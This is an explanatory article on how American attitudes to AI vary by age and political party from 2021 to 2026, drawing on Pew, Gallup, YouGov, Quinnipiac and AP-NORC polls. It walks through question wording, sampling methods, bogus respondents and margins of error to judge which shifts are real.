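# Public attitudes to artificial intelligence by age and political party, and whether young voters differ

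## How opinion about AI is polled

Pollsters in the United States have regularly asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021, and the answers vary with age and political party. Adults under 30 use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT at least as much as older adults do, but by early 2026 they were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 48% of them expected this, compared with 35% to 39% in the older groups.

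Young men helped to elect Donald Trump in 2024, then voted heavily Democratic in the midterm elections of November 2026. They may have soured on the president and on AI for the same reasons, but this is hard to establish from polls. The people who answer polls about AI are not quite the people who vote, "attitude to AI" can mean at least seven different things, and a figure for young men can move ten points in a year even if none of them changes his mind.

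### Seven questions under one name

Most of the question wordings below come from the Pew Research Center, which asked about use, trust and AI's expected effects in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026) and repeated its question about how people feel about AI in June (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup (2026), a commercial polling company, asks about salience, or how much an issue matters to people. The policy question comes from a poll of voters for the Rainey Center, a think tank, as summarized in Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*.

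| What the pollster wants to know | Wording, in whole or in part |
| --- | --- |
| Feeling | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" |
| Expected effect on society | What "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" will be in the coming two decades |
| Expected effect on oneself | The same, for the impact "on you, personally" |
| Trust | "How much confidence do you have in U.S. companies" to handle AI responsibly |
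| Policy preference | Whether it matters that presidential candidates have "a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection" |
| Salience | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" |
| Use | "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot" such as ChatGPT |

Heavy use of AI alongside pessimism about its effects is less strange than it sounds, because one person can sincerely report both. A student may use a chatbot because the rest of the class does, and still dread what it will do to the job market. People's expectations for society can also differ from their expectations for themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that in February 2026, 40% of American adults expected AI to be bad for society, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

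The wording of each question also limits what the answers show. The question on feeling asks whether concern outweighs excitement, so a person who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited is counted with one who is terrified. Answers about trust in government reflect what people think of whoever is governing. In the Rainey Center's poll, 81% of voters agreed with the item on regulation, but it mentioned no drawbacks and tied regulation to jobs, and a voter who wants very light rules could agree with it as readily as one who wants a ban.

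How prominent an issue AI appears to be depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions it. Gallup's question is open-ended, so respondents have to think of AI themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), registered voters could likewise name any one issue they wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and economic issues came first. Yet Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue in polling by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the political data analyst David Shor. Both results can be right, because an issue can outrank guns and abortion and still rank far below the price of groceries.

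Polls on the same subject can give very different numbers. In February 2026, Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots, while YouGov (2026), an online polling company, found that 63% had used AI but only 23% did so regularly. These figures differ because many people have tried AI only once. The difference in views of AI's effects on society is harder to explain. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll from August 2025, found that 32% expected the effects to be positive, compared with 16% in Pew's poll six months later. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, which 31% chose, and "not sure", which 13% chose. YouGov's middle option was "neither positive nor negative", which 16% chose. The two polls also used different kinds of sample, so the difference can't be attributed to the answer options alone, but putting both figures on one chart would make optimism appear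 to halve in six months. Pew's own polls are also not fully comparable over time, though the change is smaller. In 2021 its question about how people feel about AI opened with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, which Pew dropped from 2022 onwards.

### Young adults, young voters and Republicans

In most American polls, "young adults" means people aged 18 to 29. Young voters are a smaller group, because some young adults are not citizens, others have never registered, and many who vote in presidential elections skip the midterms. Pollsters also define voters differently. Some count everyone registered, some count only those they judge likely to vote, and some check names against official turnout records after the election ("validated voters"). In July 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,554 adults but reported its question about the campaign for registered voters only.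 A poll of young adults about AI is therefore weak evidence about the views of young people who vote.

The members of an age group also change between surveys. Most polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time and compares the averages. Someone aged 20 in Pew's 2026 survey was 15 in 2021 and could not have taken part, while a 28-year-old in 2021 has since moved into the next age group. Only a panel study, which questions the same people again, can show that individuals changed their minds. Despite the name, Pew usually publishes results from its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of respondents, as cross-sections.

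Party identification is the party a person claims when asked, which may differ from the party on their registration form or the one they last voted for. Many Americans call themselves independents, and pollsters then ask which party they lean towards. Pew counts these "leaners" with the party they name. In its June 2026 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 1,513 of the 3,488 respondents were Republicans or leaned Republican and 1,826 were Democrats or leaned Democratic, together 96% of the sample. A pollster who leaves leaners among the independents will have smaller groups of Republicans and Democrats, and probably more committed ones, so the party gap (the difference in percentage points between the two parties on the same answer) will tend to look wider. Unlike age, party identification is something people can choose to change. When a young man stops calling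 himself a Republican, his opinions about AI no longer count towards the Republican average.

### How pollsters find respondents

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew uses the Postal Service's file of home addresses, which covers 90% to 98% of the population, and mails a letter and a small payment to a random selection. It invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. Only people invited this way can join the panel, and they answer surveys online or, in a few cases, by telephone.

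Most people who are approached do not take part, though. About 12% answered the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active by June 2026, and 86% of the panellists asked that month replied. Multiplied together, these give a cumulative response rate of 3%.

Pew corrects for the missing 97% by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less until the sample matches known facts about the population. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but 16% of respondents, each young respondent counts as 1.25 people. Pew matches on age, sex, education, race, region and other characteristics, including 2024 vote and the balance of parties within each age group. It takes its party figures from a separate 2025 survey, so its AI survey is a poor guide to whether young people are changing parties. If young adults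 had been leaving the Republican Party in spring 2026, the weights would have pushed the numbers back towards those of 2025. Gallup (2026) uses the average of its own three latest polls as its party target, which reflects such a change sooner.

An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, who typically answer an advertisement or join a website that pays for completed surveys. Such samples are cheap and can be accurate for the public as a whole. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of methods at Pew, acknowledges that the two kinds of poll may give similar answers on presidential approval. Opt-in samples are much less accurate for young adults. For Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), researchers put the same questions to three samples of each kind and checked the results against benchmarks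 such as government figures on food stamps. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 2.6 points among people aged 65 and over and 11.2 points among those aged 18 to 29. The probability panels were off by less than 4 points in the younger group.

Much of this error seems to come from "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward. They often claim to be under 30, perhaps because survey companies want young people and turn others away, and they tend to answer yes to everything. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a Pew experiment in which 12% of the supposed under-30s said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. It also disputes a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of young adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its own panel, 3% agreed. In a poll about AI, bogus respondents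 would probably make young adults look keener on it than they are, though that is a guess based on how such respondents answer questions on other subjects.

They can also create a false trend. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published YouGov research in which churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 rose from 4% to 16% in six years, and it credited "in particular young men" with the rise, according to Fowle in the magazine *Premier Christianity*. YouGov later found fraudulent respondents concentrated in the groups that the survey had emphasised, and apologised. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026), a release on the British Social Attitudes survey, 4% of under-35s attend a Christian service weekly, much the same as in every year since 2017.

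Screening helps somewhat. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents. Trap questions worked fairly well. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. Matching respondents to official voter records, a method campaign pollsters like, made the sample worse. Before matching, 10% of the supposed under-30s had said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Among those who remained after matching, 25% had. A poll matched to the voter file may therefore still give unreliable figures for young people.

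Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that researchers should stop treating random recruitment as a sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both randomly recruited and opt-in samples, so they have an interest in the question, as does Pew, which uses only randomly recruited ones. A 3% response rate supports their argument, because a panel that loses so many people depends heavily on weighting. They may well be right about figures for all adults. For people under 30, though, opt-in samples missed benchmarks by an average of 11 points and randomly recruited samples by less than 4. That gap is hard to dismiss, even though most of the benchmarks concerned facts such as benefits and housing and none concerned opinions about technology.

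### How far a small group can move by chance

Even a perfectly honest random sample is off by some amount, and the amount grows as the group shrinks. The usual formula for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the group giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed in it. The 1.96 sets the range so that about 95 samples in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure, if chance were the only source of error. The remaining term, d, is the design effect, the price of weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the sample behaves like a smaller one. A common approximation is d = n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. If half the respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, d is 1.25.

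If a poll includes 400 young adults who split evenly on a question, and the design effect is 1.5, the standard error is √(1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 0.031. That gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way at 95% confidence. Comparing two such polls from different years involves error in both, so the margin for the change is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. A seven-point rise between them could easily be sampling error.

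Then the slicing begins. Half of those 400 are men, and perhaps half of the men are Republicans or lean that way.

| People interviewed in the group | Margin for one poll | Margin for a change between two polls | Margin for a change in the gap between two such groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 24.0 |

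The table's figures are in percentage points and assume p = 0.5 and d = 1.5. Claims about young men and politics usually have to meet the threshold in the last column, and they seldom do. With 100 young Republicans and 100 young Democrats polled in both years, the gap between them would have to widen by 24 points to establish that they had moved apart on AI.

Pew does somewhat better than this. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 569 adults under 30 and reported a margin of error of 4.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. A difference between two surveys of that size must be nearly 7 points to be statistically significant. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported that the share of young adults more concerned than excited about AI fell from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026. The dip may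 be noise, but the 16-point rise is far too large to be. YouGov's August 2025 poll had 1,122 respondents in all and a margin of 3.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.8. If 200 of those respondents were under 30, the margin for them was about 9 points.

If a pollster divides the public into twenty groups, on average one will show a "significant" change even when opinion has not changed, and that group is likely to get the headline. Pooling polls is an easy remedy. Combining four polls with 100 young Republicans in each reduces the margin of error from 12 points to 6, but makes it harder to tell when any change took place.

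## National surveys by age, 2021 to 2026

In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 said AI made them more concerned than excited. That was the latest of six national samples Pew has asked this question since November 2021, and McClain and Park break the answers down by age. The table shows the percentage of each group that was more concerned than excited, and the last column shows the difference between the oldest and youngest groups.

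| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults | Oldest minus youngest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 12 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 | 16 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 | 19 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 4 |

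Concern about AI among US adults as a whole has hardly changed since the summer of 2023, because opposite shifts in two age groups cancel out. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among young adults and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. It has stayed roughly level among people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65.

The only change shared by every age group was a rise in concern of 13 to 16 points between Pew's December 2022 survey and the following summer. Pew ran the December survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had tried it. Young adults were the least worried both before and after the rise. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups reached 20 points in August 2024, then closed within two years.

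Excitement among young adults has fallen more gradually. In 2021, 25% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% in 2024 and 11% in 2026. Among people over 65, the share was 11% in 2021 and has been 4% in every survey since 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of young adults who were more concerned than excited rose 16 points, while the shares who were more excited and who felt both equally each fell 8 points.

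### Which changes are larger than sampling error

Pew's age groups differ a good deal in size, and the youngest is the smallest. The June 2025 numbers come from Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and the February 2026 numbers come from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Age group | People interviewed, June 2025 | Margin of error | People interviewed, February 2026 | Margin of error |
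| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 761 | 4.2 | 723 | 4.3 |
| 30–49 | 1,785 | 2.6 | 1,774 | 2.6 |
| 50–64 | 1,261 | 3.1 | 1,323 | 2.9 |
| 65 and over | 1,196 | 3.1 | 1,290 | 3.0 |

The June 2026 survey was smaller, with 3,488 respondents, so its margins of error were wider, probably just under 5 points for young adults and 3 to 3.5 points for each older group. The early surveys were much larger but not much more precise. In 2023 Pew invited every active member of its panel and 11,201 replied, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023), but the margin for all adults was 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 points from 5,119 interviews in February 2026. Pew now invites a selection of panellists balanced to resemble the population, so it probably has to correct the results less afterwards. For the years before 2025, the margin for young adults was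 probably about 4 points.

On that basis, a change among young adults between two surveys has to reach about 6 points before it is unlikely to be chance. The small dips of 2022 and 2024 are below that threshold, and the 13-point rise after ChatGPT is well above it. The rises of 8 points in 2025 and another 8 in 2026 are each only slightly above it, but chance would rarely produce two in a row.

The decline in concern among people aged 50 to 64 is less well known but also looks real. Concern fell by 3, 4 and 5 points in successive surveys. Any one of those falls could be mostly chance, since the threshold for that group is about 4.5 points, but the total fall of 12 points over three years could not. The 3-point rise among those aged 30 to 49 between 2025 and 2026 is within the margin of error.

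Changes in the gap between the oldest and youngest adults are less certain, because each change combines the sampling errors of four figures. If the 2021 and 2024 surveys were about as precise as the 2025 survey, the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 7.4 points. The widening from 12 points to 20 only just exceeds that, and part of it may come from the different wording of the question in 2021. The narrowing from 20 points to 4 is about twice the margin. The remaining 4 points could easily be sampling error, so Pew's data now show no clear difference in worry between the youngest and oldest adults. Young adults are 8 points more worried than people aged 50 to 64, with a margin of error of just under 6 points, whereas in 2023 they were 17 points less worried.

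These tests are slightly too strict because they treat each survey as a fresh sample. Pew draws every survey from the same panel, so some people will have answered in several years. Their moods and habits of answering carry over, which makes a change more trustworthy than the formula allows. The averages of age groups cannot show whether the rise among the young comes from their generation or from the years in which the surveys took place.

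### Expected harm, and the people who are unsure

In February 2026, Pew asked respondents what impact AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years. They could choose one of five answers, from very positive to very negative, or say they were not sure. Gottfried and colleagues grouped the two positive answers together and the two negative answers together.

| Age group | Bad for society | Good for society | Not sure | Bad for oneself | Good for oneself | Not sure |
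| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 8 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 12 | 30 | 26 | 17 |
| 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 24 | 19 |
| 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 17 | 29 |

The share expecting AI to be good for society hardly varies with age. Young adults are more likely than older adults to expect harm and less likely to be undecided. The share expecting harm is 9 points higher among young adults than among people aged 30 to 49, well outside the margin of error of about 5 points.

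Some of the gap between young adults and people over 65 comes from "not sure" answers. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 52% of young adults and 44% of people over 65 expect AI to be bad for society, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. On personal harm, the gap narrows from 9 points to about 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An 80-year-old may well be unsure how AI will affect her over the next 20 years for reasons that have little to do with AI. The comparison with people aged 30 to 64 is more reliable, and young adults are more pessimistic than that group on both questions even when the undecided are excluded.

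In every age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Despite their pessimism, young adults were about as likely as older adults to want AI to slow down, at least on this question.

### Why heavy users worry

Young adults use AI a great deal but are pessimistic about it. These are the figures from the same survey, with Pew's 2024 figures for comparison.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
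| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use chatbots, 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use them daily, 2026 | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Extremely or very confident in using them, 2026 | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |

The rise since 2024 is a little uncertain, because Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. In 2026 people aged 30 to 49 were about as likely as young adults to use chatbots every day, but young adults were still ahead in some kinds of use. One in five turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those over 65. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*, a July 2025 poll on another randomly recruited panel, also found that AI users under 30 tended to use it more than older users did, and that 28% of them used it to search for information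 several times a day.

People who use AI more often tend to worry less about it. In June 2025, according to Kennedy and colleagues, 42% of people who interacted with AI several times a day were more concerned than excited about it, against 62% of those who interacted with it least. Yet young adults' concern rose by 16 points after 2024 as more of them took up chatbots, so something else must have outweighed any reduction in concern from greater use.

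One answer is that people use AI for what it does for them but judge it largely by its effects on society. A person who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter gets the whole benefit of the hour saved. Most of the harms people fear, such as fewer jobs or a flood of fake video, would come from everybody's use of AI, and a person who abstains is still exposed to them. People can therefore sensibly use AI and still disapprove of it, just as drivers can complain about the number of cars. On this view, rising use shows that people find chatbots handy but is almost no evidence of whether they are glad chatbots exist.

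Young adults' views of AI also reflect first-hand experience, not only what they have heard about it. In February 2026, Pew asked people whether chatbots helped or hurt their own creativity. Among young adults, 25% said they helped, 20% said they hurt, and another third did not use them. Among users only, about 30% of young adults said chatbots had hurt their creativity, compared with about 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 9% of those over 65. Older users might report the same harm if they were still learning to write or draw.

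People who feel they know more about AI seem to have stronger feelings about it, both concern and excitement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026. Half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about it (12% to 3%). Familiarity with AI has grown quickly among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share who had heard a lot about it rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in 2025, while among people over 65 it rose by 13 points to 32%.

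The polls offer little evidence that young people are made to use AI by their bosses and resent it. Pew found that 41% of employed young adults used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 43% of workers aged 30 to 49 and a smaller share of those aged 50 and over. Quinnipiac University found that 21% of employed members of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008, so nearly the same group as Pew's young adults) were using AI to help with their jobs. That was lower than in each of the next three generations, including millennials (aged about 30 to 45), at 37%. The two estimates for young workers may differ so much because "ever use chatbots for tasks" is a looser test than "using AI to help you do your job". Pressure to use AI at school or university is more plausible, but these questions covered only work.

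### The same turn in Gallup's figures

Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of young adults choosing "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults it was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share among young adults was therefore 10 points below the overall share in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026.

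Gallup's results support Pew's on age. Using a different question, Gallup also found that young adults were less worried than average in 2023 and that their worry has increased most since. The two pollsters differ on the public as a whole, whose opinion became less negative between 2023 and 2025 and then more negative again in Gallup's surveys but was flat in Pew's. The answer options may explain this difference. In 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts of harm and good", and a person can hold that view and still feel more concerned than excited.

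Whether the latest 11-point jump is statistically significant depends on how many young adults were surveyed. With a typical amount of weighting, a change would have to be about 8.5 points to be significant if each year's sample included 400 young adults, and 12 points if it included 200. The 20-point rise since 2024 is significant at either sample size.

Young adults also lost trust in the companies that use AI. The share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly "a lot" or "some" fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, who had been about as trusting as young adults in 2025, the share with "a lot" or "some" trust fell from 31% to 27%.

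On jobs, three pollsters agree about the direction and disagree about who is most pessimistic. In Gallup's survey the share of young adults expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in a year, but the figure for all adults was 79%, and for people aged 45 to 59 it was 84%. Young adults were still a little more hopeful than average. Pew asks about the next 20 years, and found 73% of young adults expecting fewer jobs in June 2026, up from 61% in 2024, level with those aged 30 to 64 and above the 63% of people over 65. Quinnipiac asked without a time limit, and there Generation Z was the gloomiest:

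| Generation (year of birth) | Fewer job opportunities | More | Not much difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation Z (1997–2008) | 81 | 4 | 12 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71 | 6 | 20 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 67 | 7 | 20 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 66 | 10 | 20 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 57 | 13 | 20 |

Quinnipiac telephones randomly chosen numbers, so bogus respondents are not a concern, but its age groups are small. If 200 of the 1,397 respondents belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error on their 81% was about 7 points. The 15-point difference from baby boomers is probably real, but the 10-point difference from millennials may not be. Pew's much larger sample showed no difference between young adults and people in their thirties and forties, so the claim that the youngest adults are the most pessimistic about jobs depends on one fairly small poll. However,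 Pew and Gallup data both support the claim that the youngest adults have become much more pessimistic.

Quinnipiac also found no sign that Generation Z is more worried about AI in general. In that generation, 78% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with about 80% in each generation from millennials to baby boomers, and 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, the same share as among all adults. Generation Z did differ from older generations on military uses of AI. It opposed the military's using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. Generation Z was also more opposed to the use of AI in military surveillance, at 58% compared with 36% of baby boomers. Views of the armed forces may explain much of the difference on military uses.

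### Where young adults look more favourable

A YouGov poll of Americans for *The Economist*, conducted from 13 to 16 February 2026, seems to contradict the Pew and Gallup findings. Younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI and to expect its effect on the economy to be mostly positive. Still, only 35% of all adults trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal, and no age group had a majority who did. In every age group, more people expected a bad economic effect than a good one. A change of mood cannot explain the difference between the YouGov and Pew results, because YouGov's poll took place immediately before Pew's February survey.

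Differences in wording probably explain why surveys disagree about young adults' trust in AI. "Do you trust AI?" doesn't specify what people would be trusting it to do, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day may take it to mean whether its answers are right. Quinnipiac asked specifically about AI-generated information, and 26% of Generation Z thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers and 6% of the Silent Generation. In the same poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Gallup asked instead about trust in businesses, which had fallen sharply among young adults. Someone can find a chatbot's answers reliable and still distrust the company that owns it. Quinnipiac's random telephone sample showed the same age pattern as YouGov's online panel, so the finding on trust is unlikely to result from who joins online panels.

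The finding on the economy is harder to defend. YouGov selects respondents from volunteers, using a method called sample matching. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which reports a March 2024 poll, explains that the company draws a random sample from a large Census Bureau survey, then looks in its own panel for people who resemble those in the sample on age, sex, race, education and other traits. This works well if panellists are truthful about themselves, but it does not screen out bogus respondents who claim to be under 30.

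Polls with randomly recruited samples do not show similar optimism among young adults. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share expecting AI to create jobs was lowest in Generation Z, at 4%, and highest in the Silent Generation, at 13%. In Pew's, 14% of young adults expected AI to be good for society, compared with 15% to 18% of older groups. These questions are not quite the same as YouGov's question about the economy, since AI could enrich the economy while costing jobs. Gallup's figures suggest that YouGov's pattern would have been right a year or so earlier. In 2025, 14% of young adults expected AI to increase the number of jobs, a higher share than in other age groups, but this fell to 5% in 2026. On balance, the YouGov result on the economy deserves less weight than the one on trust, and settling it would require putting the same question to a random sample of young adults.

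### Why young adults turned

Worry about work is the best supported of the usual explanations, largely because of its timing. Pew asked about both jobs and concern in 2024 and 2026, so the changes can be compared.

| Age group | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
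| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The four age groups rank in the same order by growth in fears about employment and by growth in general concern about AI. This match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries, and several of the differences are within sampling error, so the evidence is suggestive at most. It also can't show that the people who became more pessimistic about jobs were the ones who became more concerned about AI. But the only other explanation with measurements from both before and after the shift in opinion is the decline of trust in business.

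The most common version of this explanation is that companies now give AI the entry-level work they used to give graduates, and that graduates have noticed. Quinnipiac's results fit it in one respect. Only 26% of employed members of Generation Z were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, compared with 30% of all workers. These young workers' fear for the job market could be about the job they hope to get next, or about friends who have none, but no figure here separates the two.

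Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that research has found AI job losses to be far rarer than people think. It also reports that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced workers may explain some of the weak hiring of young white-collar workers. Even if so, young adults' concern would still be real. They can't see why an employer didn't reply, and a year of headlines about AI and jobs gives them a possible reason.

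Surveys give strong evidence of what young adults think about AI's effects on creativity and relationships, but weak evidence that these concerns explain the change. In June 2025, 61% of young adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of people over 65, and 58% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40%. These differences are large, although older people were also more likely to be unsure. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2025) reports a similar result from an October 2025 survey by the polling firm SSRS and the Project Liberty Institute, in which 61% of young adults expected AI to damage relationships, compared with 56% of all adults.

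In June 2025, young adults were already the most pessimistic age group about AI's effects on creativity and relationships, yet they were 9 points less likely than people over 65 to be more concerned than excited about AI overall. Their pessimism may have spread or hardened over the following year, but a single reading from 2025 can't establish that. People also seem to have others in mind when they worry about relationships, since few Americans of any age told Pew in February 2026 that chatbots had affected their own.

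People's stated reasons for concern about AI point away from job loss, even though that explanation fits the timing best. Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would erode human skills and connections, followed by inaccurate information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%) and its use for crime and other harmful purposes (11%). However, the survey covered adults of all ages and took place a year before young adults' concern peaked. People who believe that AI will take jobs may also not think of that as a "risk" in the sense the question suggests. When Pew asked people in 2021 why they were concerned, job loss was among the leading reasons.

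The share of young adults with no trust at all in how businesses use AI rose 12 points from 2025 to 2026, at about the same time as their worry about AI and by a similar amount. This distrust may be a cause of their worry, but it may equally be a result, because people who come to believe that AI will deprive them of a career are likely to think less of the firms adopting it.

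## National surveys by party, 2021 to 2026

On Pew's question about concern and excitement, the party gap closed before the age gap did. Anderson and Bishop tracked the answers by party in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), counting independents with the party they lean towards. The table shows the percentage of each party that was more concerned than excited. The 2021 figure for Republicans is approximate and comes from that year's gap of about 15 points, reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

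| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Republicans minus Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 | mid-40s | about 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 46 | 59 | 13 |
| June 2025 | 51 | 50 | −1 |

Concern rose steeply in both parties between 2021 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Over the next two years it rose another 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans, who had been the more worried party in 2023. Both parties were worried in 2025, and the gap between them had narrowed, mostly because Republican concern had fallen.

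The gap between the parties moved by 14 points from 2023 to June 2025, far too much to be chance. If the parties' shares of the sample were the same as in June 2026, Pew interviewed about 2,200 Republicans and 2,600 Democrats in June 2025. The margin of error would then be about 3 points for the gap and about 4.5 points for the change in the gap since 2023.

Republicans had been the more worried party in Pew's earlier surveys, and the gap closed completely only after August 2024. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in that period, and his administration favours rapid AI development. Republicans may have become less worried because their own side was now in charge of the technology. Some people also changed party in those years, which may account for part of the shift.

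Pew's published party series stops in 2025, and McClain and Park broke the June 2026 answers down only by age. The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by just 2 points between the two surveys, to 52%. If the two parties are about equal in size, a 20-point gap in 2026 would need that share to be about 62% among Democrats and 42% among Republicans. The Republican share would have had to fall another 8 points in a year, which is possible, since it had fallen 9 points in the previous two years.

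### Democrats pull ahead in 2026

Other pollsters' 2026 surveys all found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. In a May poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 59% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society. The gap looked larger in September, though on a more strongly worded question. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious.

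That 24-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points if the poll included 500 people from each party, a reasonable guess given that YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,401 registered voters. So the gap is real, but its size depends partly on the question. The 29% counts only Republicans who called the risks "very serious", not those who think they are fairly serious. YouGov also reports independents separately, which would widen the gap if they include people who lean towards a party.

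AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. As Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A gap of 22 points is more than twice the 9 points that YouGov had found on much the same question in May:

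| Thought AI was moving too fast | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |

Democrats gave almost the same answer both times, and the whole difference is among Republicans. Trump may have influenced them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on the poll, note that some leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and that Trump had pushed back, citing competition with China. His pushback is a party cue, a signal from a party or its leader that supporters may use to form their own opinion. It would be expected to move Republicans and leave Democrats where they were. But the two polls came from different pollsters using different kinds of sample, and the difference between the two gaps (13 points)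 is only a little larger than its likely margin of error (about 10). One pollster asking the same question before and after Trump spoke would provide much better evidence.

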